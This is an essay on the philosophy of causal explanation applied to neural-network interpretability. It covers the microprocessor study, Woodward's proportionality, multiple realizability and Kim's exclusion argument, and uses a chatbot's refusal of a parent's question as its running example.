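The best-known test of how much an investigator can learn from such a list is *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), which applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console of the 1970s. Another team had already dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and reconstructed all 3,510 transistors and their connections. A simulation built on this work gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at every moment, and is accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours".

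One experiment disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether the game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of disabling the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game draws its first frame | 1,560 |
| Two of the three games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| All three games still start | 1,565 |

(The published figures add up to one more than the total.) Every transistor in the first three rows meets Woodward's minimal condition for being a difference-maker for at least one game. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, that aren't specific to any game. Presumably only some games need a given operation to start. Jonas and Kording therefore call it grossly misleading to conclude that the 186 transistors in the third row include some "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

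Other methods did no better. Some transistors switched on at rates closely related to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none of the examples Jonas and Kording picked out was directly involved in setting that brightness. A statistical search for the main patterns across all the transistors recovered the chip's clock signal and its memory read-write signal. Both are real features of the chip, but finding them revealed little about how it processes information.

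Electrical engineering students learn a much better account. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts on and off. For example, an instruction can make the arithmetic unit add two stored numbers and save the result. This account leaves out nearly everything about individual transistors, yet an engineer can use it to predict what the chip will do with programs that nobody has written yet. It is therefore better by the interventionist's own standard, because engineers can use it to answer more what-if questions. The study is good evidence against equating a complete list of unit effects with an explanation, though it does not refute the idea that explaining is showing what an outcome depends on.

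### Poor methods on an intelligible system

An obvious objection is that the chip was intelligible and the researchers studied it badly. Michael Lewicki of Case Western Reserve University told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that one group's failure to work out a chip does not show that a whole field would fail after decades of developing special tools and theories. Jonas and Kording partly agree, describing their own use of the methods as "naïve" and suggesting what would have worked better. They could have looked for transistors whose removal disrupts only addition if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running, and they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them.

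This reply is largely right, and it supports the interventionist. Checking whether a game starts is a crude experiment, and intervening on one transistor during one simple operation would have revealed far more. But the reply also implies that full access was not enough. The investigators needed to know which operations to isolate and which outcomes to record, and they had the concept of an adder only because people had used it to design the chip. Lewicki similarly says that data is necessary but not sufficient. Astronomers had plenty of data on planetary motion before Newton explained it.

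Trained networks resemble the chip in some ways and the brain in others. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski calls the comparison between brain and chip "provocative, but misleading", and the article notes that a brain's behaviour, unlike a chip's, varies. Networks are closer to the chip in this respect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that researchers can observe a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene anywhere as precisely as they like, yet understanding "remains elusive". As with the brain, nobody has a designer's diagram for checking an account of how a trained network works. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) raises the resulting problem of how to verify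 that a method has succeeded.

Successful prediction is one answer to that problem. OpenAI researchers correctly predicted a sparse model's mistakes on long nested lists. They had described an operation as well as recording which parts mattered, so they could say how the output would change with the input.

### Pearl's ladder and a refusal

The microprocessor study shows that there is more than one kind of what-if question, and that evidence for one kind is easily mistaken for evidence for another. Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, or "rungs": association, intervention and counterfactuals. Joshi and colleagues apply these levels to a model that refuses some requests. Their last question is about a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

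| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusals? | An observer can predict refusals from this layer | Whether the model uses that information |
| Intervention | Does overwriting the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer changes refusals under the conditions tested | Whether this is *the* mechanism of refusal, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
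| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak succeeded, what change would have made the model refuse? | That change would have led to a refusal on this run | Whether the same is true of other prompts |

Evidence from one rung does not establish claims on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. This finding concerns wording more than error. They used rules to assign verbs such as "encodes" to rungs, and language models did most of the classifying.

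The step from intervention to counterfactual is the easiest to overlook. In the medical test of Steerling-8B, the model caught only eight fewer hazards when the hazard concepts were switched off, but the result changed in 42 cases. The net effect therefore reveals little about what the edit did to any particular patient's case. A parent who asks why the chatbot refused *them* is asking about one run, and so needs an answer from the counterfactual rung. Woodward deliberately left such questions out of his 1997 paper, which deals only with general patterns, although he expected his account to extend to single events.

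### Running the same moment again

Counterfactual questions are usually hard because nobody can repeat the past. If a patient takes a drug and recovers, no trial can show for certain whether that patient would have recovered without it. In Pearl's three-step method for such questions, an investigator uses what happened to infer the unobserved conditions that contributed to it (*abduction*), changes the variable of interest (*action*), and works out the consequences with those conditions held fixed (*prediction*). In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the question is whether it would have written "Rome" if its fifth layer had been in the state that "The Colosseum is in" produces.

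They argue that overwriting the activations carries out only the middle step. The other two require a *structural model*, a set of equations that specifies how all the relevant variables interact, and they think that most counterfactual claims in interpretability are really claims about interventions. For questions about units, this seems too cautious. A network is itself a set of equations, and its output can be written as

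y = F(x, s, θ)

where x is the prompt, θ the weights and s any random numbers used to choose between words. If an engineer has recorded all three, abduction has nothing left to infer. The engineer can run the network again on the same prompt with the same random numbers, overwrite the fifth layer, and see what it writes. The result is the answer to the counterfactual question. The random numbers do matter, because if they differ between the two runs, the reply may change without any edit.

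An architectural guarantee therefore lets an engineer answer questions on the counterfactual rung, but the engineer can do the same for any other network that can be rerun exactly. The architecture also lets a person work out some of the answers from the panel, without running the network. In Woodward's terms, it exhibits answers that would otherwise exist only in principle.

Joshi and colleagues' argument is much stronger when the question concerns a meaningful concept. No variable in the network's equations is defined as "the chatbot thinks this request is dangerous". Someone has to propose that certain activations amount to that thought, and several proposals may fit the evidence equally well. If friendly texts in a data set are always about holidays and hostile ones always about politics, no analysis of that data can separate the model's representation of tone from its representation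 of topic. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, adding a particular direction in activation space to the model's internal state may reliably produce refusals. This lets a researcher control refusals, but the direction may mix several concepts, and the model may not use it in its ordinary processing.

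For the parent, the difference is between two similar claims. "If the 'poisoning' unit had been off, the reply would have begun with 'Never'" is exactly true, given the figures on the panel. "If the chatbot had not taken the question to be about poisoning, it would have answered" may also be true, but it requires the further premise that having the unit off amounts to not taking the question that way. The architecture doesn't guarantee this premise, and there is some reason to doubt it, because an edit at the last step doesn't change anything the backbone has already done with the question.

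### Which "why" the position answers

If the parent wants to know what caused the refusal, the interventionist is right that showing what it depended on is a complete answer. The panel shows part of this precisely. But the parent may be asking whether they deserved to be turned away, which can't be determined from the chatbot's internal dependencies.

Motivating reasons are harder to classify, because what-if questions can clearly help identify them. The corrupt Chancellor would have dropped the sugar tax if her husband had sold his drinks company, but not if the tax had turned out to do nothing for children's health. These facts about what her decision depended on are strong evidence of what she was acting on. But they concern the company and the children as she saw them, and neither would appear as an entry on a complete list of her neurons and their effects. An interventionist can use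 such variables, but has to get them from somewhere other than the list.

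## The objection that unit-level causes have the wrong level of detail

A causal claim can be true and still contain the wrong amount of detail. Suppose someone has trained a pigeon called Sophie to peck only at red targets. Sophie sees a scarlet target and pecks. It would be misleading to say that she pecked because the target was scarlet, since she would also have pecked at a crimson one. It is better to say that she pecked because the target was red. According to *Proportionality* (2021), the example comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, who thinks the claim about scarlet is actually false in this case.

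People who look for explanations at a higher level than units can make the same complaint about the parent's panel. It shows an exact figure for "poisoning", but the chatbot would have refused at many other figures too. If exact figures are like shades of red, a complete and accurate record of them could still leave out what mattered.

### Required and enough

Yablo, in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, wants a cause to be *required* for its effect, so that nothing less would have done, and *enough* for it, so that nothing more was needed. Woodward reports a more exact version, which compares a property C with more general and more specific ones. C is proportional to an effect E if and only if

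1. for any property more general than C, if it had been present without C, E would not have happened; and
2. for any more specific form of C, if C had been present without that form, E would still have happened.

"Red" meets both conditions, while "scarlet" fails the first and "coloured" fails the second. Red is more general than scarlet, and Sophie would still have pecked if the target had been red but not scarlet. She would not have pecked if it had been coloured but not red.

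The definition also applies to a unit. Suppose the activation of "poisoning" was 0.73 when it contributed 4.2 to the score of "Sorry". As before, the refusal lasts until the unit falls to a little under two-thirds of its actual strength, an activation of about 0.47. The activation did not have to be exactly 0.73, since 0.6 would have produced the same first word, but being above zero was not enough, since at 0.3 the reply would have begun with "Never". The proportional cause is that the activation was above 0.47.

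This objection holds only if the effect being explained is the word. If someone asks why "Sorry" scored exactly 9.0, an activation of 0.73 is the right level of detail, because any other activation would have given a different score. This is why Woodward insists that people specify the effect before judging the cause. The panel's figures have the right level of detail for explaining the scores they add up to, but they are more precise than necessary for explaining the word, which is what the parent saw.

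Yablo's own interest was in mental causes. Someone in pain would have winced even if the pain had involved slightly different brain activity, so Yablo considers the pain a better candidate for the cause of the wince than the exact brain state. Anyone who wants to explain a chatbot's refusal by a belief or a goal, rather than by the chatbot's activations, can try the same argument.

### Woodward's first formulation and two counterexamples

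If proportionality were necessary for causation, many ordinary claims would be false. People say that drinking hemlock killed Socrates, although eating the leaves would also have killed him. Woodward therefore treats the claim about scarlet as true but less explanatory. It meets his minimal condition for causation because changing the target from scarlet to blue stops the pecking.

In 2010 he proposed that the possible states of a cause should line up with the possible states of its effect. Ideally, a causal claim would give accurate information about when each state of the effect occurs and nothing more, so that every change in the cause went with a change in the effect. "Red or not red" lines up perfectly with "peck or no peck", but a long list of shades does not, because switching from scarlet to crimson makes no difference to the pecking.

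Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, describes a variable that passes this test but should not, with the two values scarlet and cyan. Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so these values match the two outcomes as well as "red" and "not red" do. The formulation therefore gives no reason to prefer "red". Franklin-Hall adds that such a variable can be constructed for any event by pairing the exact state that occurred with another exact state that would have changed the outcome.

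Researchers make comparisons of this form whenever they set a unit in a neural network to zero and observe the effect. Such an experiment on "poisoning" compares an activation of 0.73 with an activation of 0. It correctly identifies a difference-maker, but it doesn't test 0.3 or 0.6, so it can't show where the threshold lies.

One reply to Franklin-Hall is to disqualify variables that leave out relevant possibilities. In *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, McDonald imagines a factory that makes paint chips only in scarlet and cyan. If every chip Sophie could encounter comes from that factory, a variable with only those two values is adequate. If she could also encounter a beige or olive green chip, the variable is inadequate because it has no value for that chip. On this view, the proportional cause depends on what is possible in the situation. Comparing an activation of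 0.73 with 0 would be adequate for a unit that could only be on or off, but the concepts in Steerling-8B can take any activation between 0 and 1.

Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober raised a different difficulty, which Woodward also discusses. Suppose Y is a function of X that equals 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. If a cause must include no more detail than its effect requires, then "X was 3" is too specific a cause of Y's being 6, because Y would also have been 6 if X had been 22. Yet it seems absurd to deny that X's being 3 caused Y to be 6. The example also counts against the 2010 formulation, under which a function that gives the same output for two inputs is worse than one that never does.

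Neural networks contain many such functions. A neuron that replaces negative sums with zero has the same activation whether its inputs add up to −1 or −5. An accurate description of that neuron would fail the 2010 test simply because the neuron works this way.

### Woodward's revised principle

Woodward accepted both counterexamples and replaced the formulation. Under the revised principle, when several causal claims about the same effect all meet the minimal condition, people should prefer, other things being equal, those that more fully show the pattern on which the effect depends. A claim can fall short by implying a dependence that doesn't exist, which he calls *falsity*, or by leaving out one that does, which he calls *omission*. Omission comes in degrees, so proportionality does too.

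| Claim about the pigeon | 2010 formulation | Revised principle |
|---|---|---|
| It pecked because the target was scarlet and not some other colour | Fails, since some other colours also lead to pecking | Omits the other reds |
| It pecked because the target was scarlet and not cyan | Passes | Omits every other colour |
| It pecked because the target was red and not some other colour | Passes | Complete |
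| The target was scarlet, and a rule gives the pigeon's response to every shade | Fails, since many shades lead to the same response | Complete |

The last row matters most for the parent's panel. Naming an exact shade is no longer a fault in an explanation that also includes the rule.

### Lists of every possible cause

If a fuller explanation is better, it is not obvious where to stop. Franklin-Hall notes that Sophie might also peck if someone gave her food, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum. "There was a red target, or food, or tickling, or stimulation" is a worse explanation than "there was a red target", because it contains so little about what happened on this occasion. Yet a demand for completeness seems to favour it, because it covers more possibilities. Franklin-Hall calls the problem with such overly abstract explanations "explanatory hypoxia". By the same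 standard of completeness, an ecologist could no longer explain a shortage of rabbits by an increase in foxes, and would have to say that there were more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens.

We can give an even emptier explanation of this kind for a network. We can define a variable that is "yes" when the whole network is in any state that makes it write "Sorry", and "no" otherwise. This variable matches the outcome in every case, but the parent learns nothing from hearing that its value was "yes".

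Woodward replies that the list treats several variables as if they were values of one. A variable can have only one value at a time. A cannonball, for example, cannot have a mass of both 10 and 20 kilograms. But a target can be red while someone tickles the pigeon, and an experimenter can change either without changing the other, so colour and tickling are separate variables. Merging them loses information. A blindfold would stop Sophie from responding to red but not to tickling, and only an account with separate variables can represent that difference. By the revised principle, the merged list is worse *because* it is less complete. And if the red target alone made her peck on a particular occasion, Woodward thinks the possibility of tickling is arguably irrelevant to that peck.

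This reply supports the panel's layout. An engineer can set "poisoning" and "household chemicals" independently, so an account that keeps them separate shows more of what the refusal depended on than one that merges them into "something made the model refuse".

The reply has a drawback that Franklin-Hall had already identified. If an explanation may contain many variables, someone can build one that uses exact shades and covers everything that the explanation in terms of red covers. Completeness then gives no reason to prefer "red", and proportionality can no longer show that the higher level is better.

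### Permission without a requirement

Woodward accepts this consequence. In his view, citing an exact colour, together with a function that maps every colour to pecking or not pecking, works as well as citing "red". It is less economical, but it neither omits nor misrepresents any dependence. Proportionality permits people to use the coarser variable when "red" is enough, but does not require them to.

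A picture hook shows how the detailed version works. In an example from Christopher Hitchcock's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, a hook can hold 20 pounds, and a picture that weighs 32 pounds falls off the wall. One explanation is that the picture weighed more than 20 pounds. Another has two parts:

W = 32

F = g(W), where g(W) is 1 if W is greater than 20 and 0 otherwise

W is the weight in pounds, and F is 1 if the picture falls. The first line gives the actual weight, and the second gives how falling depends on weight. Hitchcock thinks most writers on proportionality have assumed that a single description of the cause must give both. When the two are given separately, 32 pounds is not too specific.

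Hitchcock even prefers the exact weight, because the owner may also want to work out what the picture would cost to ship, whether one person could lift it, or whether a 40-pound hook would hold it. "More than 20 pounds" helps in judging one hook and little else. In his reply to Hitchcock, Woodward agrees that a cause with several effects may need to be described in more detail than any one of those effects requires.

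The same consideration supports giving the exact activation in the panel. The threshold of 0.47 applies only when "Sorry" has its present score and the competing word scores 7.5. If the competing word scored 8.5, the threshold would be 0.64. The activation affects the scores of words throughout the vocabulary, and anyone who knows it and the fixed weights can work out the threshold for any competition among those words.

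Exact figures have a further advantage if the chatbot chooses its words at random in proportion to their probabilities. If the choice is between "Sorry" and "Never", "Sorry" has about an 82% chance of being chosen at an activation of 0.73, but only about 54% at 0.5. Both activations are above the threshold, so "above 0.47" hides this difference. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* reads Woodward as in effect recommending against *lossy compression*, which is simplifying a variable in a way that discards information about its effect. It also criticizes him for offering far less about cases that involve chance than about cases that don't.

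According to *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, Woodward later gave up trying to show that higher-level explanations are superior, though defenders of other accounts of proportionality still try to. Some of these accounts make proportionality a condition on the truth of causal claims, so their defenders must explain how it can be true that drinking hemlock killed Socrates. Woodward's weaker principle avoids this problem. If it is right, the fact that units are fine-grained is not enough to establish the objection that unit-level causes have the wrong level of detail.

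### One input or the whole function

The objection can still succeed if a record of units contains the exact values but not the function. Whether the record omits the function depends on which part of the model it covers.

The objection about excessive detail fails for the last step of a model like Steerling-8B, from concepts to words, because a concept's contribution to a word is proportional to its activation, by the same factor in every text. From a contribution of 4.2 at an activation of 0.73, a parent can calculate the contribution at any other activation and, given the contributions to rival words, the threshold as well. This explanation has the same two parts as the one for the picture hook, with activation in place of weight.

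It is different in the backbone, where units interact. Suppose that two units there have activations u and v, both equal to 1, and that their joint effect on the score of "Sorry" is either

uv or u + v − 1

Both formulas give 1 on this prompt, and both give 0 if an engineer sets either unit to zero, so a record of what each unit contributed would be identical in the two cases. But on another prompt, where both activations are 2, the first formula gives 4 and the second gives 3. With both units at zero, the first gives 0 and the second gives −1. The record fits both patterns of dependence, so nobody could tell from it which one the network has.

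A unit-by-unit readout of the backbone compares the state that occurred with one alternative per unit, so it is closer to "scarlet and not cyan" than to a colour chart with a rule. Repeating this on more prompts would fill in more of the pattern, as would rules about when a weight matters, like those Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found for a minority of weights.

The weights contain the whole function, but only in the way quantum electrodynamics contained superconductivity before anyone had explained it. So the critics are right that a readout of the backbone is a poor explanation of the refusal. By Woodward's standard, it is poor because even a very precise readout includes too little about what the reply depends on.

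### What the listener does not know

If proportionality permits several levels, something else has to settle which one to use. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, propose that it is the listener's situation. They treat an explanation as a message from a speaker to a listener who is uncertain about how the world works and has something to decide. The value of a message m is the difference that it makes to how well the listener can expect to do:

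goodness of m = expected reward after hearing m − expected reward with no explanation

In their version of the pigeon case, Bob has seen the bird peck at a scarlet target. He wants to buy targets to show off its talent, but he doesn't know whether it would also peck at crimson or blue. That leaves four possibilities: scarlet only, scarlet and crimson, scarlet and blue, or all three. He gets a reward of 1 for buying exactly the right set and 0 for anything else. His friend Alice knows that the bird pecks at scarlet and crimson.

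If Alice answers "because it's red", Bob can rule out the two possibilities in which crimson fails. He can also reason that she would have said "because it's coloured" if blue worked too, so he buys scarlet and crimson. If she answers "because it's scarlet", she cites a real cause, but Bob will infer that no other colour works and buy the wrong set. If he initially thought the four possibilities equally likely, he had a one-in-four chance of guessing right. The goodness of "red" is then 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The goodness of "scarlet" is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, so a true explanation at the wrong level is worse here than no explanation.

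Which answer is better can depend on what Bob already knows. If he knew that the bird pecks at every shade of red, and wanted to replace a target he hadn't seen, "scarlet" would help him and "red" would not. Similarly, an engineer deciding how far to weaken the "poisoning" unit needs the activation and the threshold. Those numbers would be of little use to a parent deciding how to reword the question, who needs to know which kinds of wording lead to refusals.

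The designer of a panel usually can't know who will read it. For such cases, Harding and colleagues suggest a general-purpose decision they call a *manipulation game*. The listener picks one variable to change and scores a point in each circumstance where some change to it would alter the outcome, with more likely circumstances counting for more. By this standard, a good panel would direct readers to the unit where a change would most often switch the model between refusing and answering across many requests. That may not be the unit that contributed most to a particular refusal.

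The account has been worked out only for small examples that its proponents acknowledge are contrived. It also assumes that the listener already knows what the variables are and is uncertain only about their values and how they are connected. That is a serious limitation here, since most parents have never heard of a "poisoning" unit. Harding and colleagues note that explanations are often most useful when they introduce new variables, but they leave such explanations to future work.

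The right level of detail is relative to the listener, but it isn't subjective. A message counts as an explanation only if it cites a real cause, and whether it helps a listener with given beliefs and aims is a matter of fact. Harding and colleagues accept that the best explanation for someone with odd beliefs or aims may lack the usual virtues. They give the example of a fatal carriage accident, which a physician attributes to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defective brake and a civic planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. Each describes part of the same causal story to an audience with different decisions to make. None of them could make the shrubbery a cause by finding it interesting, and Alice would be wrong to tell Bob "scarlet" even if she preferred that answer.

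## Whether one reason can have many mechanisms

Chatbots from two companies might refuse to answer the parent for the same reason, perhaps that the question seems dangerous, even though they share no units. If that is possible, the reason is not identical to any particular set of units, and a perfect record of one chatbot describes only one way of having that reason. Philosophers call a state *multiply realizable* if different lower-level states can produce, or "realize", it. Since the 1960s, multiple realizability has been the best-known argument against reducing psychology to physics.

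### Pegs and money

*The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober 1999) gives a version of Hilary Putnam's favourite illustration, a wooden peg. A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch on each side. A cubical peg measuring 15/16 of an inch on each side fits through the square hole but not the round one. Putnam explains this by the sizes and shapes of the peg and the holes. Someone could instead list the properties of every particle in the wood, but the result would be the same with different particles as long as the dimensions stayed the same. Putnam did not mind whether people called the list a terrible explanation or no explanation at all.

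Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to whole fields of study. His example from economics was Gresham's law, which is roughly that bad money drives out good, because people spend the coins they value less and keep the others. Fodor accepted that every monetary exchange is a physical event, but some exchanges involve strings of shell beads, some dollar bills, and some a signed cheque. A physical description that covered them all would be "wildly disjunctive", a list of unrelated items joined by "or", and it is very unlikely that any law of physics would mention it. Fodor expected the same of psychology, since nervous systems may reach one psychological end by many neurological means, and machines might reach it without neurons. He presented this as a judgement about how the world will probably turn out, and said that his reasons were not "knock-down" ones.

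Even if Fodor is right that a reason doesn't consist in any single mechanism, the mechanism in a particular case can still explain the action. Sober points out that cigarette smoke may contain several substances that cause cancer, and that different brands may contain different ones. "Smoking causes cancer" would then have many realizations, but the chemistry would still be relevant to why a particular smoker fell ill. He adds that the peg's particles, unlike its green colour, help explain which hole it fits, though in more detail than most people want.

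Putnam answered that more general explanations are objectively better because scientists are looking for laws. Sober replies that scientists also look for laws about the details. This seems right, so the parent can learn something from the panel even if another chatbot's panel would look completely different. Multiple realizability is therefore a poor argument for ignoring the units, though it is a good argument against identifying the reason with them.

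### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim used multiple realizability against physicalists who accept it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, he argued that they must either deny that types of mental state make a causal difference or identify those types with physical types after all.

His argument starts from the supposition that a mental property M causes a piece of behaviour B. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, set it out in roughly these steps:

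1. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, so some physical property P is sufficient for B.
2. M *supervenes* on P, which means that M cannot change without some physical change. But M is not identical to P, because other physical properties could realize M.
3. If P is sufficient for B, no distinct property that supervenes on P causes B. This is the *exclusion principle*.
4. So M does not cause B, which contradicts the supposition.

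The first step is an assumption about physics in the human case, but it is plainly true of a neural network, because the arithmetic of the units determines the output once the prompt and any random numbers are fixed. If the units are enough to produce "Sorry", it is hard to see what a reason could add.

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit replied that a property can explain an event without producing it. In one of their examples, a closed glass flask cracks as the water inside it nears boiling point. A particular group of molecules strikes a bond in the glass and breaks it. The water's temperature doesn't break the bond, but it makes it almost certain that some molecules will strike hard enough to do so. If these had missed, others would have cracked the flask. They compare the temperature to a computer program, which ensures that certain things happen while the circuits produce them, and they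 call this kind of explanation *program explanation*.

A chatbot's reason might explain a refusal in the same way, by ensuring that some sufficient combination of units is active. The parent would then know that the refusal did not depend on the particular units that produced it. But on this reply only the units are causes in the full sense, which is much of what Kim wanted. The reply also needs a further condition to rule out the empty variable "in some state that makes the network write 'Sorry'", because that variable also ensures that a suitable cause is present.

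A more direct response is that the obvious test of whether a reason has any effect of its own cannot be run. The test would hold every unit fixed, change the reason and see whether the output changes, but the reason supervenes on the units, so it cannot change while they stay the same. Sober makes a similar point about the peg. Most people have no answer when asked what would happen if its dimensions were different and every particle stayed as it was. He uses this against Putnam's claim that the particles explain nothing, but it counts equally against Kim's claim that the higher-level property explains nothing. An investigator can, however, hold the higher-level property fixed and change the details beneath it.

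### A system with two units

Take a system with two units, whose activations are u₁ and u₂. It acts whenever

u₁ + u₂ ≥ 1

Let M be a higher-level variable that is "yes" if the sum reaches 1 and "no" otherwise. Here is what happens when an engineer removes one unit, by setting it to zero, in three states where the system acts.

| State (u₁, u₂) | Sum | After removing u₁ | After removing u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
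| (0.7, 0.6) | 1.3 | Sum is 0.6, stops acting | Sum is 0.7, stops acting |
| (0.7, 1.2) | 1.9 | Sum is 1.2, still acts | Sum is 0.7, stops acting |
| (1.2, 1.1) | 2.3 | Sum is 1.1, still acts | Sum is 1.2, still acts |

The unit u₁ has an activation of 0.7 in both of the first two states, but removing it stops the action in only one. In the last state, an engineer who removed one unit at a time might conclude that neither mattered. Yet in all three states the system acts because the sum reaches 1, and once M is fixed at "yes", the action doesn't depend on which two numbers make up that sum.

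Woodward calls this relation *conditional irrelevance*. Lower-level variables are irrelevant to an effect, conditional on a higher-level variable, if interventions at either level can change the effect, but no intervention on the lower-level variables changes it while the higher-level variable keeps its value.

The phrase "consistent with that value" matters when interpreting experiments. Removing u₁ at (0.7, 0.6) stops the action, but it also switches M to "no", so it is no evidence that the details matter when M is held fixed. To test that, the engineer has to change the units while keeping their sum at 1 or more. If she lowers u₁ to 0.2 and raises u₂ to 0.9, for example, the system still acts. Removing units one at a time, the usual experiment on networks, shows whether each unit matters in the circumstances, but cannot by itself show whether the unit still matters once a higher-level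 variable is held fixed.

Woodward holds that conditional irrelevance is much stronger than multiple realizability. A variable is multiply realizable if *some* different lower-level states give it the same value, whereas conditional irrelevance requires that *all* the states that give it that value have the same effect. "At least one unit is above 0.5" is multiply realizable because it is true at both (0.7, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.1), but the system acts only in the first state, where the sum is 1.3, and not in the second, where it is 0.8. Almost any coarse description has many realizations, so multiple realizability alone doesn't explain why Putnam's and Fodor's examples are convincing. The shape of the peg is a good explanation because every rigid arrangement of particles with that shape goes through the same hole.

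As with proportionality, the answer depends on which effect is being explained. Suppose the strength of the action equals the sum. The states (0.7, 0.6) and (0.7, 1.2) then lead to actions of strength 1.3 and 1.9, although M is "yes" in both. M explains whether the system acts, but explaining how strongly it acts requires the sum. If u₁ also sets off an alarm on its own, even the sum is not enough to explain the alarm. Similarly, the fact that a chatbot took a question to be dangerous might explain why it refused, but not the length or wording of the refusal.

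### How often the details drop out

Woodward admits that complete conditional irrelevance is an ideal case. Even given the temperature and pressure of a gas, the positions of its molecules can affect its later behaviour, though these exceptions have a probability of zero. He quotes the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who observe that if lower-level details were not mostly irrelevant in this way, an engineer would have to model quarks to model a bulldozer. In a system like that, there would be no higher-level explanation to find, even if people badly wanted one.

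Minds probably fall somewhere in between. Woodward thinks it plausible that facts about the brain make a difference to many psychological phenomena even when the psychological variables are fixed. If so, an explanation that combines neural and psychological variables is better than a purely psychological one. In *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*, Robertson (2021) builds on this and argues that independence from lower-level facts comes in degrees. A region can govern itself and still depend on the national government for money and trade agreements. Similarly, biologists could ignore most of quantum mechanics when physicists discovered it, even though atoms would not be stable without it.

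When the details are conditionally irrelevant, Woodward considers the higher-level explanation no worse than the detailed one, but not necessarily better, as he did with "red". If a reason passes this test, a parent who knows it could therefore learn nothing more from the units about whether the chatbot would refuse.

### Whether the higher-level cause excludes the lower

List and Menzies go further and argue that the higher-level cause can exclude the lower one. Their main example comes from experiments at Caltech, where Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach. A computer program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy. Many different firing sequences have the same average, so the same intention can have many neural realizations. List and Menzies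 ask whether the monkey reached for a piece of fruit because of its intention or because of the exact firing pattern on that occasion.

On List and Menzies's account, one property causes another if, in all relevantly similar situations, the effect is present whenever the cause is present and absent whenever the cause is absent. The intention meets both conditions. The exact pattern fails the second, because if it had been absent, a slightly different pattern would probably have realized the same intention, and the monkey would still have reached for the fruit. List and Menzies call the intention's causal relation to the movement *realization-insensitive*. They conclude that the intention was a cause of the movement and the exact pattern was not, which is the reverse of Kim's exclusion.

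List and Menzies do not think the higher-level property is always the only cause. If a pigeon has learned to peck only at crimson, then the target's being crimson causes the pecking and its being red doesn't. And if the slightest change in how an intention was realized would have prevented the movement, the intention and the exact pattern that realized it can both be causes. On their view, the exclusion principle is true of some systems and false of others, and nobody can tell which without investigating the system. This is an advance on treating the principle as a truth of logic. Kim would object that he meant a different kind of causation, in which a cause *produces* its effect. List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained production except as sufficiency, and a man's taking a contraceptive pill is sufficient for his not becoming pregnant without causing it.

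Their conditions resemble Woodward's, but they consider only nearby alternatives, while he considers every variation consistent with the higher-level variable. Woodward also rejects the step from insensitivity to exclusion, because he thinks a causal claim can be true even when the cause is not proportional to its effect. McDonnell (2016) also objects to the demand for proportional causes, calling it a "bug" and warning that no rescue of mental causation should depend on it.

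The two-unit system suggests that Woodward is right. At (0.7, 0.6), List and Menzies would deny that the exact state caused the action, since (0.71, 0.6) would have led to the same action. But if each unit could only be off or at its present value, only one of the four possible states would reach 1, and the exact state would also qualify as a cause. It would be strange if the other settings the hardware allowed determined whether those activations caused the action. Even their stricter account excludes only the exact state. With u₂ held at 0.6, u₁ being at least 0.4 meets both conditions, so there are still unit-level causes, and the parent's panel can report them.

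### Equally accurate networks

Engineers can train the same design many times, so neural networks seem well suited to finding one reason with many mechanisms. Some differences between the trained networks are trivial, since reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network computing exactly the same function. Training from different random starting points can produce deeper differences. Statisticians call the set of models that perform about equally well on a task a *Rashomon set*, after Kurosawa's film about witnesses who give conflicting accounts of a crime.

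Madsen and colleagues review the evidence on such sets. In 2022, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues reported that models that perform equally well can have different internal mechanisms. That year, Marc-Etienne Brunet and colleagues found that models with almost identical accuracy can yield contradictory explanations, in which the same feature counts in favour of an output in one model and against it in another. Brunet and colleagues had no way to predict when this happens.

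A small invented example shows how it is possible. A lender gives each applicant a score j for job history and a score s for savings, and in all the data s happens to be exactly twice j. Two models rate applicants as follows:

model A: 3j − s

model B: s − j

Both models give an applicant with j = 2 and s = 4 a rating of 2, and their ratings match for everyone else in the data. But the exact breakdown of that applicant's rating is +6 from job history and −4 from savings in model A, and −2 from job history and +4 from savings in model B.

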